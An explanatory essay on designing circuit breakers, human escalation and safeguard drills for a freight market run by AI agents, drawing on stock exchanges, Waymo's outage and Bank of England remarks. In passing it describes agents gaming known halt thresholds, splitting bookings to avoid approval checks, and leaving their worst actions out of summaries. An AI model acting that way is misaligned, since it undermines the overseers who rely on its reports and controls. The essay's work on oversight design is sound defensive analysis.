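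But the agents read the same weather forecasts and traffic news. If their shared reactions raise the standard deviation to 30, the threshold of 150 is only 1.67 standard deviations above the mean. If the counts roughly follow a bell curve, about 4.8% of minutes exceed the threshold, and the breaker trips about 23 times a day.

It takes very little shared behaviour to cause this. If *σ* is the standard deviation of one agent's bookings per minute and *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents, the standard deviation of the total for *n* agents is:

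*S* = *σ* × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

With 1,000 agents, a correlation of only 0.008 is enough to triple *S*, because 1 + 999*ρ* is then about 9. Distinguishing that correlation from zero by comparing two agents would take about 60,000 minutes of joint records, or 125 working days. Designers therefore cannot choose a threshold from tests on a few agents and have to measure the variation in the platform's total.

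Some evidence suggests that language models react alike. *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, from the investment newsletter klementoninvesting, describes a simulation in which Andrew Lo of MIT and his colleagues gave seven models 64 scenarios about a share, with different prices, valuations and analysts' views. More capable models changed their valuations less when the inputs changed. The newsletter argues that using a variety of models would not help much, since they draw on the same data. The study concerned share valuations, but a booking platform would have the same problem if agents reacted to a storm in nearly the same way.

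The designers can then work out how many false trips they can afford. Suppose a needless 15-minute halt delays 1,500 bookings at £10 each, for a total of £15,000, and a crisis costs £600,000. The breaker saves money if it trips falsely fewer than about 40 times for each crisis it prevents. If the designers guess that a crisis would occur every two years, they can accept about 20 false trips a year. With a standard deviation of 30, that rate gives a threshold of about 208 requests a minute.

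Nobody knows how often crises will occur, but the guess has little effect on the threshold. Assuming one crisis in ten years would raise the threshold only to about 220. The bell curve is a less reliable assumption, because real traffic tends to have more extreme minutes than it predicts. Designers should check the threshold against the busiest minutes in the logs.

The threshold also needs an upper limit, so that the breaker trips while there is still something to save. If serious harm starts when *X* slots are on hold, holds can grow by at most *g* a minute, and the platform takes *d* minutes to measure and act, the threshold *θ* must satisfy:

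*θ* ≤ *X* − *g* × *d*

Suppose harm starts at 2,400 held slots, or 80% of the board. With the cap of 200 a minute and a delay of two minutes, agents can hold another 400 slots before the breaker acts, so the threshold can be at most 2,000, or 67%. If buyers pay about three minutes after placing a hold, roughly 300 slots, or 10%, are held on an ordinary day. A threshold of 60% is therefore below the limit and well above ordinary use. Without the cap, the agents could lock the entire board in a minute, and a breaker that took two minutes to act would be too late.

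A threshold should be a proportion of normal activity, for the same reason that the Dow's circuit breakers had to change from points to percentages. If the platform grew until its agents averaged 140 bookings a minute, a fixed threshold of 150 would trip in about a fifth of all minutes, even if the agents acted independently.

### How much to stop

A breaker that only slows things down does little harm when it trips by mistake, so it can have a lower threshold than one that stops everything. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, applies this idea to AI agents that trade inside a controlled market with gates to the outside world. Its breakers would react to signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of a resource, or a burst of newly created tools. The mildest responses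 would raise the cost of transactions or limit the fastest agents in one part of the market, and the strongest would pause all non-essential activity.

Tomašev and colleagues give no thresholds and have not tested the scheme, which they intend for much larger networks of agents than exist today. The freight platform could adapt it as follows.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| 30% of slots on unpaid hold | A £5 fee for every hold beyond one per load, and lower limits for the fastest owners |
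| 60% of slots on unpaid hold | No new holds, though buyers can still pay, cancel and book urgent loads |
| 60% on unpaid hold and prices at twice their usual level | No activity except cancellations and urgent loads |

These levels should depend on the milder safeguards. Under the graded default described earlier, half the board ends up on hold when 300 agents lose contact with their hauliers, so a halt at 45% would stop the market while that default was working. If the platform instead capped unconfirmed holds at half the board, the share on hold could never reach 60%, so the breaker would also have to count refused requests for holds.

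Stopping only part of a market can disrupt the rest, as happened to exchange-traded funds in August 2015. Suppose the platform freezes the northern routes, which account for 30 of the 100 bookings a minute, and those buyers look for lorries elsewhere. Bookings on the other routes then rise from 70 a minute to 100, 43% above normal. A breaker set at 50% above normal would almost trip there too, although nothing had been wrong on those routes. The platform should freeze all the routes that can replace one another, or raise the fee on the others as soon as it freezes one.

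A halt also has to stop everything the agents have started. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent may have delegated work to other agents, so whoever stops it needs a reliable record of those sub-tasks. A buying agent might have a helper negotiating with hauliers by email, and the helper would carry on during the freeze unless it was stopped too.

### How long to stop, and how to restart

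A halt is useful only if conditions improve while it lasts. In 2010, a five-second halt was enough because the trouble came from programs that traded in milliseconds, and other buyers were ready to step in. In 1997, a half-hour halt was either too short or no help at all.

On the freight platform, hauliers would add 1,500 slots during a 15-minute halt, but 1,500 requests would also build up, so waiting alone gains nothing. The halt has to change what the agents ask for. If the breaker trips at 60%, 1,800 slots are on hold, three for each of 600 loads. Limiting buyers to one slot per load returns 1,200 of these to the board. With the 1,200 slots that were still free and the 1,500 new ones, that makes 3,900 slots for 1,500 waiting requests. If buyers instead keep their spare holds and every waiting buyer also asks for three slots, they request 4,500 slots when only 2,700 are free, and the breaker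 soon trips again.

The halt must therefore last long enough for the platform to release spare holds and tell the agents about the new rule, which software can do in a minute or two. Hauliers need longer to put more lorries on offer, and staff need time to review the halt. Fifteen minutes seems a reasonable first setting. During a longer halt, buyers may leave for hauliers' own websites, where the platform can't count holds.

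Exchanges usually restart trading with an auction. They collect orders during the halt and match them all at a single price, so nobody gains from being fastest. After August 2015, they changed the auctions so that a share with too many sellers stays halted longer while the permitted price range widens. The freight platform could likewise match the waiting requests in one batch, with urgent loads first.

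It could then reopen gradually, as a software breaker does in the half-open state. For example, it could accept 50 new requests a minute for five minutes, then 100, and then return to the normal cap of 200. It should reopen only after the share of slots on hold falls well below the trip level, say to 30%. If it reopened as soon as the share dropped below 60%, a few new holds would close it again.

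Tomašev and colleagues would allow a system to resume only after somebody has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. This protects against reopening while the crisis continues, but some crises take days to explain. American exchanges reopened after 15 minutes in March 2020, although nobody knew when the selling would end. The freight platform could set a time limit for the diagnosis and then reopen under the one-hold rule, even if nobody has found the cause.

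### Who may override it

Trading on the American stock market halts automatically when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, which protects the exchanges from pressure to halt trading or to keep it open. The freight platform earns money from bookings, so its managers would have a reason to keep its market open or to reopen it early.

The safest arrangement makes it easier to stop the market than to restart it. Any one of the five duty staff could trip the breaker by hand or extend a halt, but reopening early would require two of them and a written reason. Nobody could raise the threshold during a halt, and any temporary change would expire automatically. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that automated oversight systems may also need permission to interrupt agents, because these systems can react faster than people. The platform could let such a system stop the market but not reopen it early.

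Removing a breaker permanently is a separate decision, best made outside trading hours. China's regulator waited until the market had closed before removing its breaker.

### The magnet effect

A trading halt can speed up the price fall it was meant to stop. If traders expect a halt soon, those who want to sell will try to do so before it starts, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

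Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing show how a circuit breaker can push prices towards its own threshold, even when investors are rational and all know the rule. In their model, optimists borrow to hold more shares. They can't sell during a halt, so a large fall could ruin them, and they have to pay off their loans before trading stops. To do this they must sell to pessimists, who will buy only at a low price. The price at the moment of the halt therefore reflects only the pessimists' view, even if there are few of them. As prices near the threshold, they fall further and swing more widely than they would without a breaker, which makes a halt more likely. The model leaves out panic and mistakes, the main reasons for having halts, so it shows a drawback of breakers but not whether they are worthwhile.

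The empirical evidence for a magnet effect is mixed. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which capped each share's daily move at 7%, and found that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but they found only weak evidence of a similar effect near the lower limit. China's experience in 2016 also fits the theory, and the regulator mentioned a magnet effect when it suspended the country's circuit breaker. But traders were already nervous about the currency and the end of a ban on share sales by large investors, so prices might have fallen as quickly without the breaker.

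However, Abad and Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reaches its limit goes into a short auction. The US working group found no clear sign of one in March 2020. On 16 March the S&P 500 closed 12% down, one percentage point from the second threshold, without having reached it that day.

These differences suggest that the effect depends on how much traders stand to lose if a halt catches them. In China the second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first, and reaching it closed the market until the next day. In Spain and the United States, a trader caught by a halt usually had to wait only minutes. Other differences between the markets could also explain the results, and the studies concern human investors and conventional trading programs. AI agents that read the platform's terms in full and act within seconds might rush to get ahead of a halt sooner.

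Freight buyers would have a reason to rush to hold slots before a halt. At the earlier figure of £4 per minute of delay, a 15-minute halt costs a buyer without a slot £60, while an early hold costs nothing, or £5 with the extra fee. The platform can remove this incentive by cancelling any unpaid hold made in the ten minutes before the breaker trips. A buyer that grabbed a slot at 58% would lose it at 60%. Some buyers with real loads would also lose their holds, but they would enter the reopening batch with everybody else. An agent could still get round the rule by paying for slots immediately, but it would risk £500 on each one.

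### The Bank of England and trading agents

In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility (Breeden, 2026). She asked whether markets need an equivalent of circuit breakers for AI, which could slow or halt all trading if faulty models set off a collapse. She also said that keeping a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic.

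Breeden presented these breakers as something for research to explore. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described the speech as a potential change of approach by the Bank, which had said for years that existing rules were sufficient. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a group that advises the Bank had already discussed in February how agents might shorten decision times so much that existing kill switches struggle to keep up.

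On 11 November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. A few days later, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised the concern that legitimate agents acting for bank customers could accelerate bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. A halt would be harder to use in a bank run, since stopping withdrawals tends to frighten depositors more.

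The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) states that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and their interactions. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited so far, but wants safeguards to develop as agents gain more authority. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms reported agents that could act within defined limits, 22% reported agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. There is therefore still time to design circuit breakers before most trading agents act alone.

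Such a design could draw on Project Logos, which the Bank runs with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. In the project, language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) listed the work as ongoing in June and reported no findings. The project's aims include comparing the agents with simple rule-based ones, finding out what makes them act alike, and trying interventions. At least for agents that manage portfolios, the experiments could provide an estimate of *ρ*, which a threshold depends on heavily.

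### Published or hidden triggers

Stock exchanges publish the exact percentage thresholds for their circuit breakers. For agent markets, Tomašev and colleagues instead recommend withholding the details of monitoring and oversight from every agent, so that none can game them.

If a threshold is known, buyers can rush to get in before the halt, and someone who would profit from a halt can cause one. For example, a haulier that also takes bookings on its own website might have its agents place enough holds to freeze the platform. AI agents make both more likely because they can monitor the measured quantity continuously and act together without agreeing to.

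But a fixed threshold doesn't stay secret for long. When the breaker first trips, every agent watching the share of slots on hold learns roughly where the threshold is, and their owners can share what they learned. The platform's staff and any buying agents it runs would know the threshold from the start and could profit from that, whereas a published rule would at least give everyone the same information.

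Publishing the rules for a halt also helps honest participants prepare. Developers can test their agents against a halt only if they know what it does, and shippers with urgent loads can use the rules to arrange another lorry in time. Pilots who lose radio contact are safe largely because everyone knows what they will do next, and a market that is about to halt is similarly safer when participants know what will happen.

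The platform could draw a new threshold at random each morning from a published range of 55% to 67%. When the share is at 55%, an agent would know only that the next percentage point has a one in twelve chance of tripping the breaker. This gives it less reason to rush at that moment. The chance rises as the share climbs, reaching one in two at 65%, so a random threshold spreads out the magnet effect but does not remove it.

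The strongest reason for secrecy is to prevent manipulation by a few owners. The platform can publish what it measures, what each response does, how long a halt lasts and how trading restarts, while keeping secret the day's exact threshold and the checks for owners acting together. It should publish the rule that cancels late holds most prominently, because the rule discourages a rush only if the agents' developers know about it.

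## Escalating to humans

A 15-minute halt gives the platform's five duty staff time to review what happened, but at five minutes a case, they can settle only 15 cases before trading reopens. The designers therefore have to decide in advance which cases should go to a person.

### What goes to a human, and what the human sees

The safe defaults and the fallback protocol settle most unusual cases without human help. An agent should escalate when its rules don't cover the situation, when it and its partner still disagree after reading the platform's record, or when the next step is high-stakes and hard to undo. While it waits, it follows its safe default.

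Staff should not take cases in order of arrival. A better order ranks them by the loss that a minute of staff time prevents:

*v* = *q* × *L* / *t*

Here *L* is the possible loss, *q* is the chance that a person's answer prevents it and *t* is the time the answer takes. If vaccines worth £20,000 may spoil, and a person has an even chance of saving them with ten minutes of work, *v* is £1,000 a minute. For a dispute over a £120 surcharge that takes five minutes, with the same odds, *v* is £12 a minute.

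The screen should show the decision the agent needs, the drawbacks of each option, and what will happen if nobody answers, and when. It should also show the relevant part of the log, since an agent's summary may leave out its worst actions.

Staff should answer by choosing from a short list of commands, such as confirm, release, extend the hold or suspend this agent. Ordinary code can carry these out identically for every agent, whereas several hundred language models might interpret a typed instruction differently. Every command should expire unless somebody renews it. People under pressure sometimes make things worse, as Knight Capital's staff did when they removed the good code from seven servers.

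### Sixty cases an hour

Five people can each handle 12 cases an hour, or 60 in total. On an ordinary day agents escalate 0.5% of the 6,000 hourly bookings, or 30 cases an hour, so the staff are busy half the time. If cases arrive at random and vary in length, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 16 seconds.

This comfortable figure says little about a crisis, because waiting times rise steeply near the limit. At 55 cases an hour the average wait is nearly ten minutes. Above 60, which is 1% of bookings, the queue grows for as long as the cases keep coming. If *a* cases arrive an hour, the staff can handle *c*, and the rush lasts *T* hours, the number left waiting is:

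*Q* = (*a* − *c*) × *T*

If a crisis raises the escalated share to 10%, 600 cases arrive an hour. The staff can clear 60 an hour, so after half an hour (600 − 60) × 0.5 = 270 are waiting. Even if no more arrive, clearing them takes 270 / 60 = 4.5 hours. By then most of the lorries have left or gone home.

Five minutes is also optimistic for an unfamiliar case. At 15 minutes each, the staff can handle only 20 cases an hour. After the same half hour, 290 cases are waiting, and clearing them takes 14.5 hours.

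The platform could hire enough people for the worst day. It would need 50 to keep up with 600 cases an hour, but on ordinary days they would share 30 cases an hour, leaving each person with three minutes of work per hour. California legislators have considered a fixed staffing ratio for driverless taxis. One version of the bill SB 1246, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three cars at all times. The same ratio would give the freight platform 333 staff for its 1,000 agents. They could handle the crisis, but on ordinary days each would see one case every 11 hours.

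### Deciding once for a whole group

Many cases in a crisis share the same few causes, so the platform can group the cases and ask a person to decide once for each group. Agents would attach a reason code, the haulier and the route to every escalation, and software would use these to sort the cases.

Suppose that 570 of the 600 cases in an hour come from a closed motorway, a failed computer system at a large haulier and a flooded depot. Three people take one cause each and need 20 minutes to decide what to do. The remaining cases arrive at 30 an hour and the other two people can handle 24, so they are only two cases behind when their colleagues rejoin them. Grouping has to catch more than 90% of the cases here, because all five people together can handle only 60 an hour.

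When one decision covers a whole group, a mistake affects everyone in it. If a person decides wrongly 5% of the time, 600 separate decisions produce about 30 scattered mistakes, while a single decision for all 600 has a 5% chance of being wrong for all of them. Two people should therefore agree on any order that covers a large group, and the platform should apply it to perhaps 20 bookings and check the result before extending it to the rest. Agents with an unusual load, such as vaccines, also need a way to leave the group.

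Each case still needs a default that takes effect if nobody answers. If unanswered cases lapse after ten minutes, the queue can't grow beyond the 100 or so cases that arrive in that time. But without grouping, the staff would answer 60 cases an hour and the default would apply to the other 540, or 90% of the total. The designers should therefore choose the default as carefully as if there were no staff.

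### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo had a queue of this kind when its driverless taxis stalled on 20 December 2025. The overload arose in the same way, although the cars all belonged to one company rather than to different firms.

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

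According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, some lights failed as early as noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It reported that the 829 cars operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more of the kind the regulator counts as needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

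Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so at least three-quarters of the crossings involved no long stop. Although each car made requests only occasionally, together they overwhelmed the people answering.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the company had more than 2,500 cars across all its cities. Even with every assistant on shift, each would have had about 36 cars. The actual ratio on the evening of the outage is unknown because Waymo declined to give it to the city's supervisors at a hearing in March 2026.

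The waiting cars also obstructed one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet law, staff may have to free some cars before others, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. Staff who make one decision for a group of agents may therefore also need to set the order in which the agents act on it.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". The timeline supports him, since traffic lights had been dark for five hours before the surge and managers then took almost another hour to suspend the service. One Waymo manager told the hearing that the power company had been too optimistic about when it would restore supply, and another said that Waymo had wanted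 to finish trips in progress.

The company has since made two changes that fit the case for group decisions. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces requests. Both changes deal with power cuts, but Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city in November 2026 after heavy rain flooded streets and cars again blocked junctions. An alert that counted all requests for help would cover causes that nobody had listed.

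At a conference with the commission on 9 January, Waymo claimed that its stoppage data were confidential, but it released them three weeks later. In April the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, meet standards for their remote staff and report when vehicles become immobilised, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

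Three days later, Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the city's Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In September, the Public Utilities Commission's decision was still only a proposal (CPUC, *Track 1A Decision*, 2026). In November, the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from state freeways as an "imminent hazard", but because of more recent incidents (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

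### Why people take over badly

More staff would have shortened Waymo's queue, but a person who answers may still answer badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then does little on ordinary days, loses practice, and has to take over when something has gone wrong and the task is harder than usual.

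Understanding the situation takes time. Bainbridge noted that plant operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The freight staff would have no time to prepare like this when a case appeared on their screens. In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), people made decisions with different amounts of help from an automated adviser, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide than those who had kept some part in the decisions. One of the five staff should therefore watch the whole market throughout the day and be ready to brief the others.

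The evidence on loss of skill is more mixed. Casner and colleagues (2014) had airline pilots fly a simulator without the usual automation. The pilots still controlled the aircraft fairly well by hand, but many struggled to keep track of their position and to recognise failed instruments. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help them spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found growths in about 28% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in about 22% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. Judgement seems to fade sooner than manual skill, which is discouraging for the freight platform, because its staff contribute only judgement. They could keep in practice by booking some ordinary loads themselves each day.

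People also respond to fewer alarms when many are false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) used alarms to interrupt students during a task and varied the share that were genuine. Most students responded to roughly that share of the alarms, so when one in four was genuine, they ignored about three in four.

On the freight platform, the detector for failing partners raises about 126 alarms an hour, of which 4.5% are real. Sending every alarm to staff would give them twice as many cases as they can handle. If they also behaved like the students, they would check about six an hour and catch one real failure roughly every four hours. The platform therefore has to run the simple checks in the fallback protocol first. These leave only about five cases an hour. The platform can also monitor the share of escalations that staff dismiss without acting, and adjust the rule that produces most of the dismissed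 cases.

### Finding the right person at another firm

When a problem involves two firms, staff at one need to reach someone at the other who can act. San Francisco's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times during the power cut, and one of its staff spent 53 minutes on hold. A car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA, the city's transport-planning agency. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had slowed its answers on the hotline as well as its replies to the cars.

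The mayor got through by texting Waymo's chief executive, and Mass Transit (2026) quotes the messages. At 5:46 p.m. he reported that a car was blocking a fire engine. Waymo stopped taking passengers soon afterwards, but the messages suggest the mayor didn't learn this at once. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive wrote that all the locations were clear and apologised that her teams had not told him.

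A personal connection like the mayor's can't replace a procedure. Suppose 200 developers and 300 hauliers use the freight platform. If each firm had to know whom to call at every firm on the other side, they would need to keep 60,000 pairs of contacts up to date. A directory run by the platform would need only 500 entries. Each entry should name a duty contact who has authority to stop the firm's agents and can be reached on a line that doesn't depend on the staff who answer the agents' requests.

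Both sides also need to be talking about the same thing. The platform could give each dispute a case number, show both firms the same extract from its record, and require a reply that lists what the firm has stopped, when, and what is still running. With a required reply, the mayor would have learned at about 6 p.m. that the service had stopped.

### Stopping agents that belong to somebody else

Sometimes nobody answers, or the owner refuses to act. Someone else then needs the power to intervene.

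California's new rules for driverless cars are one example of how to give people limited power to intervene. Local emergency officials can issue an electronic order that closes an area. The company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, and no others may enter while the incident lasts. The officials never take control of a car. The orders work because the state can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars don't comply.

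The freight platform could do much the same for a route or a haulier. Its own software can refuse an agent's requests, so it wouldn't have to rely on the agent to obey. Hauliers should be able to ask for such an order but not issue it, because a haulier might use it to keep buyers away from a competitor. The platform also has to verify who is asking, since a forged order would be an easy way to disrupt the market. Its terms should settle in advance who pays when it stops an agent by mistake, because staff will hesitate if they fear that the platform will have to pay for every needless stop.

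A suspended agent can still book through hauliers' websites, where only the haulier, the shipper's payment provider or the agent's owner can stop it. On the open internet, the owner may be impossible to identify. For markets as a whole, Breeden asks both whether each firm can use its models well and whether the system can observe and contain the models' behaviour. A kill switch for the whole market would need an authority with legal power over every firm, and financial regulators come closer to having that power than any operator of a booking platform.

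### Approval for every action, or only for large ones

Having a person approve everything an agent does would be the surest way to keep people in control, but Breeden doubts that this is realistic, and the staffing figures support that doubt. To approve 6,000 bookings an hour at five minutes each, the platform would need 500 people on duty, one for every two agents. With five people it could approve only one booking in a hundred, and if they hurried, they would soon approve bookings without thinking.

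When people no longer approve routine actions such as bookings, however, it may be unclear who is accountable for them. Breeden suggests that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed, but she doesn't set one out. Her argument also leaves open who will notice an error that builds slowly without triggering an alarm.

There is a good case for keeping human approval of large or irreversible actions, which are rare enough for staff to review properly. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which finds that agents' failures are distinctively risky because people have fewer opportunities to intervene. Approval preserves one such opportunity just before the agent acts. Suppose 15 bookings an hour on the freight platform are each worth more than £5,000. Approving them would raise the staff's load from 30 cases an hour to 45 and the average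 wait to about two minutes, which is tolerable for a booking of that size.

But such a rule would not have stopped the storm scramble, in which every hold was small and easy to cancel. An agent can also split a £10,000 commitment into 20 bookings of £500, whether to avoid the check or because smaller lorries are cheaper. The platform should therefore apply the threshold to an owner's total over several hours. An action can also stop being reversible, as when a lorry leaves at two and its booking can no longer be cancelled.

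Approval rules also need a default for when no one responds. For most purchases, the agent should treat silence as a refusal. But if it needs a replacement lorry for vaccines at three in the morning, the whole load may be lost if no one answers. The shipper can approve such exceptions in advance, for example by allowing the agent to spend up to £1,500 on a replacement when refrigerated goods are already on the loading bay.

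## Testing the safeguards before they are needed

The circuit breaker and the rule that lets an agent spend £1,500 on a replacement lorry at three in the morning are rarely used, so a defect in either can stay hidden for years and come to light in the middle of a crisis. The platform's engineers can look for such defects by running drills that trigger a safeguard when there is no crisis.

Drills can show how reliably a safeguard acts when triggered, though not whether a crisis will come. The freight platform might go years before an interaction crisis, but its engineers can gather this evidence within a month by tripping the breaker sixty times.

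### Sixty clean trips

The earlier calculation for a year without a crisis also applies to trips. If the breaker fails, independently each time, on a share *p* of the occasions when it should act, the chance of *n* clean trips in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5% and *n* at 60, this is 4.6%, so after 60 clean trips the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the breaker fails no more than about 5% of the time. This limit is roughly 3/*n*, so a limit of 1% takes about 300 clean trips and a limit of 0.1% about 3,000. If one trip fails, the engineers need 93 in total to support the 5% figure. In practice they would fix the fault and start counting again, because the earlier trips tested different code.

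The result applies only to the conditions the engineers tested. Sixty successful trips on quiet Sunday mornings are weak evidence of how the safeguard will behave in a storm in which agents send 6,000 requests a minute. Sixty identical trips are hardly better than one, since ordinary code does the same thing when given the same input. The engineers should therefore vary the load, the time of day, the mix of agents and the staff on shift, although they will then learn less about each condition. Ten successful trips under each of six conditions are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% in any one of them.

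Live drills also cost money. At the earlier figure of £15,000 for each needless halt of the whole market, 60 trips would cost £900,000. On a single route with 2% of the bookings, each trip would cost £300, or £18,000 for all 60. Drills on one route don't show what happens when buyers move to other routes, so the engineers also need a few full halts in the quietest hours. They can run the remaining drills on a test copy of the platform.

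A breaker that trips on time may still not end the crisis. Load shedding in Iberia activated as planned, but the grid collapsed anyway. The engineers can test whether the breaker helps by letting agents hoard on the test copy, first with the breaker on and then with it off, and comparing how many loads move. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the test agents behave like the real ones.

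### Four tests for the freight platform

The engineers should write down in advance what result would fail each test, because it is easy to explain away a bad result afterwards.

To test the safe default and the fallback protocol, the engineers silence a haulier's agent in separate runs before it confirms a slot, after it confirms, after the buyer pays, and after the lorry sets off. If the agent goes silent before confirming, the buying agent should carry out its ten-minute hold. If it goes silent later, both sides should follow the rule for settling commitments. The test fails if the buying agent books a second lorry during the hold, searches for the driver's phone number, or ends up with a record of the booking that differs from the haulier's. The engineers then stop the platform's all-clear for 300 large buyers at once. That run fails if unconfirmed holds exceed the cap of 1,500 slots.

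Testers can easily force a trip by feeding the breaker a false reading of 60%, but this skips the part of the system that measures holds. Some trips should therefore start with test agents placing holds until they really cover 60% of the slots, or 1,800. Serious harm starts at 2,400 held slots, and holds can grow by at most 200 a minute, so the platform has at least three minutes to stop accepting ordinary holds after the share passes 60%. The test fails if the platform still accepts them after three minutes, if it refuses cancellations or urgent loads, or if a buying agent's helper keeps negotiating by email.

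The next test floods the duty staff with 600 mock cases in an hour, of which 570 come from three causes. The test fails if the software leaves more than 60 cases to handle one by one, the most the staff can clear, or if any case goes ten minutes without an answer or a default. The quality of the answers matters too. Reid and colleagues recommend sampling finished work and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, and where somebody could have intervened. They would record the reviewers' accuracy, speed and confidence, and any handoffs between agents that the reviewers missed. Confidence is worth recording because staff who are sure of a wrong account won't ask for help.

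Finally, the engineers restart the market after a forced halt, with 1,500 requests waiting. The test fails if the breaker trips again within the hour, if a booking is lost or duplicated, or if reopening depends on one particular person being available.

Ordinary code can check most of these conditions from the platform's record. This is an advantage over using a language model as a judge, which Reid and colleagues warn may make the same mistakes as the agents it is judging.

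### When one safeguard undoes another

Safeguards that work individually can still interfere with one another. The five safeguards form ten pairs, and for each pair the designers can ask what happens to one while the other is acting. On the freight platform, they might find the following conflicts:

| Safeguards | Conflict | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit and circuit breaker | After a trip, buyers have to return 1,200 spare holds, but each cancellation needs a token and many agents have none left | Separate capacity for cancellations |
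| Circuit breaker and escalation | The trip sends all 1,800 held bookings to the staff, who would need 30 hours to go through them | Only urgent or very large bookings go to staff, and the rest take their default |
| Safe default and circuit breaker | Ten-minute holds all lapse during a 15-minute halt, every agent asks for a replacement at reopening, and the breaker trips again | Staggered lapse times, and one reopening batch for all the requests |
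| Circuit breaker and fallback protocol | Buyers can't pay during a full halt, so payment deadlines pass and sound bookings lapse | Deadlines that stop running during a halt |
| Circuit breaker and safe default | Agents mistake the platform's refusals for a failed partner and start booking elsewhere | A refusal code that names the halt and its end time |

Grid operators in Spain and France faced this kind of conflict shortly before the Iberian blackout, when their protocol for damping oscillations raised the voltage.

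Designers can find many conflicts by reading the rules side by side, but others appear only under load. The engineers should also combine tests, for example by forcing a trip while the staff are flooded, or by silencing a large haulier during a restart. Running every pair of tests 60 times would take 600 runs, which only a test copy can handle.

### What rehearsals have uncovered

Aviation regulators once accepted a test programme in place of a record of passenger service. A twin-engined airliner that loses an engine over the ocean must reach an airport on the other, so regulators limit how far from an airport it may fly. The usual limit was 60 minutes' flying time on one engine. Under American guidance from 1988, a type of aircraft could have its limit raised to 120 minutes and then 180 after years of reliable service. On 30 May 1995, about a week before its first passenger flight, the Boeing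 777 with Pratt & Whitney engines received 180-minute approval on the basis of its test programme.

Instead of relying on the service record, the FAA required Boeing to fly 1,000 test flights and the engine maker to run an engine through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground. Boeing also had to review what had gone wrong on earlier twin-engined aircraft, show how the new design dealt with it, and track every problem that the tests exposed. One problem appeared when Pratt & Whitney first flew the engine on a Boeing 747. The engine surged, meaning the airflow through it broke down, and the company modified it before continuing.

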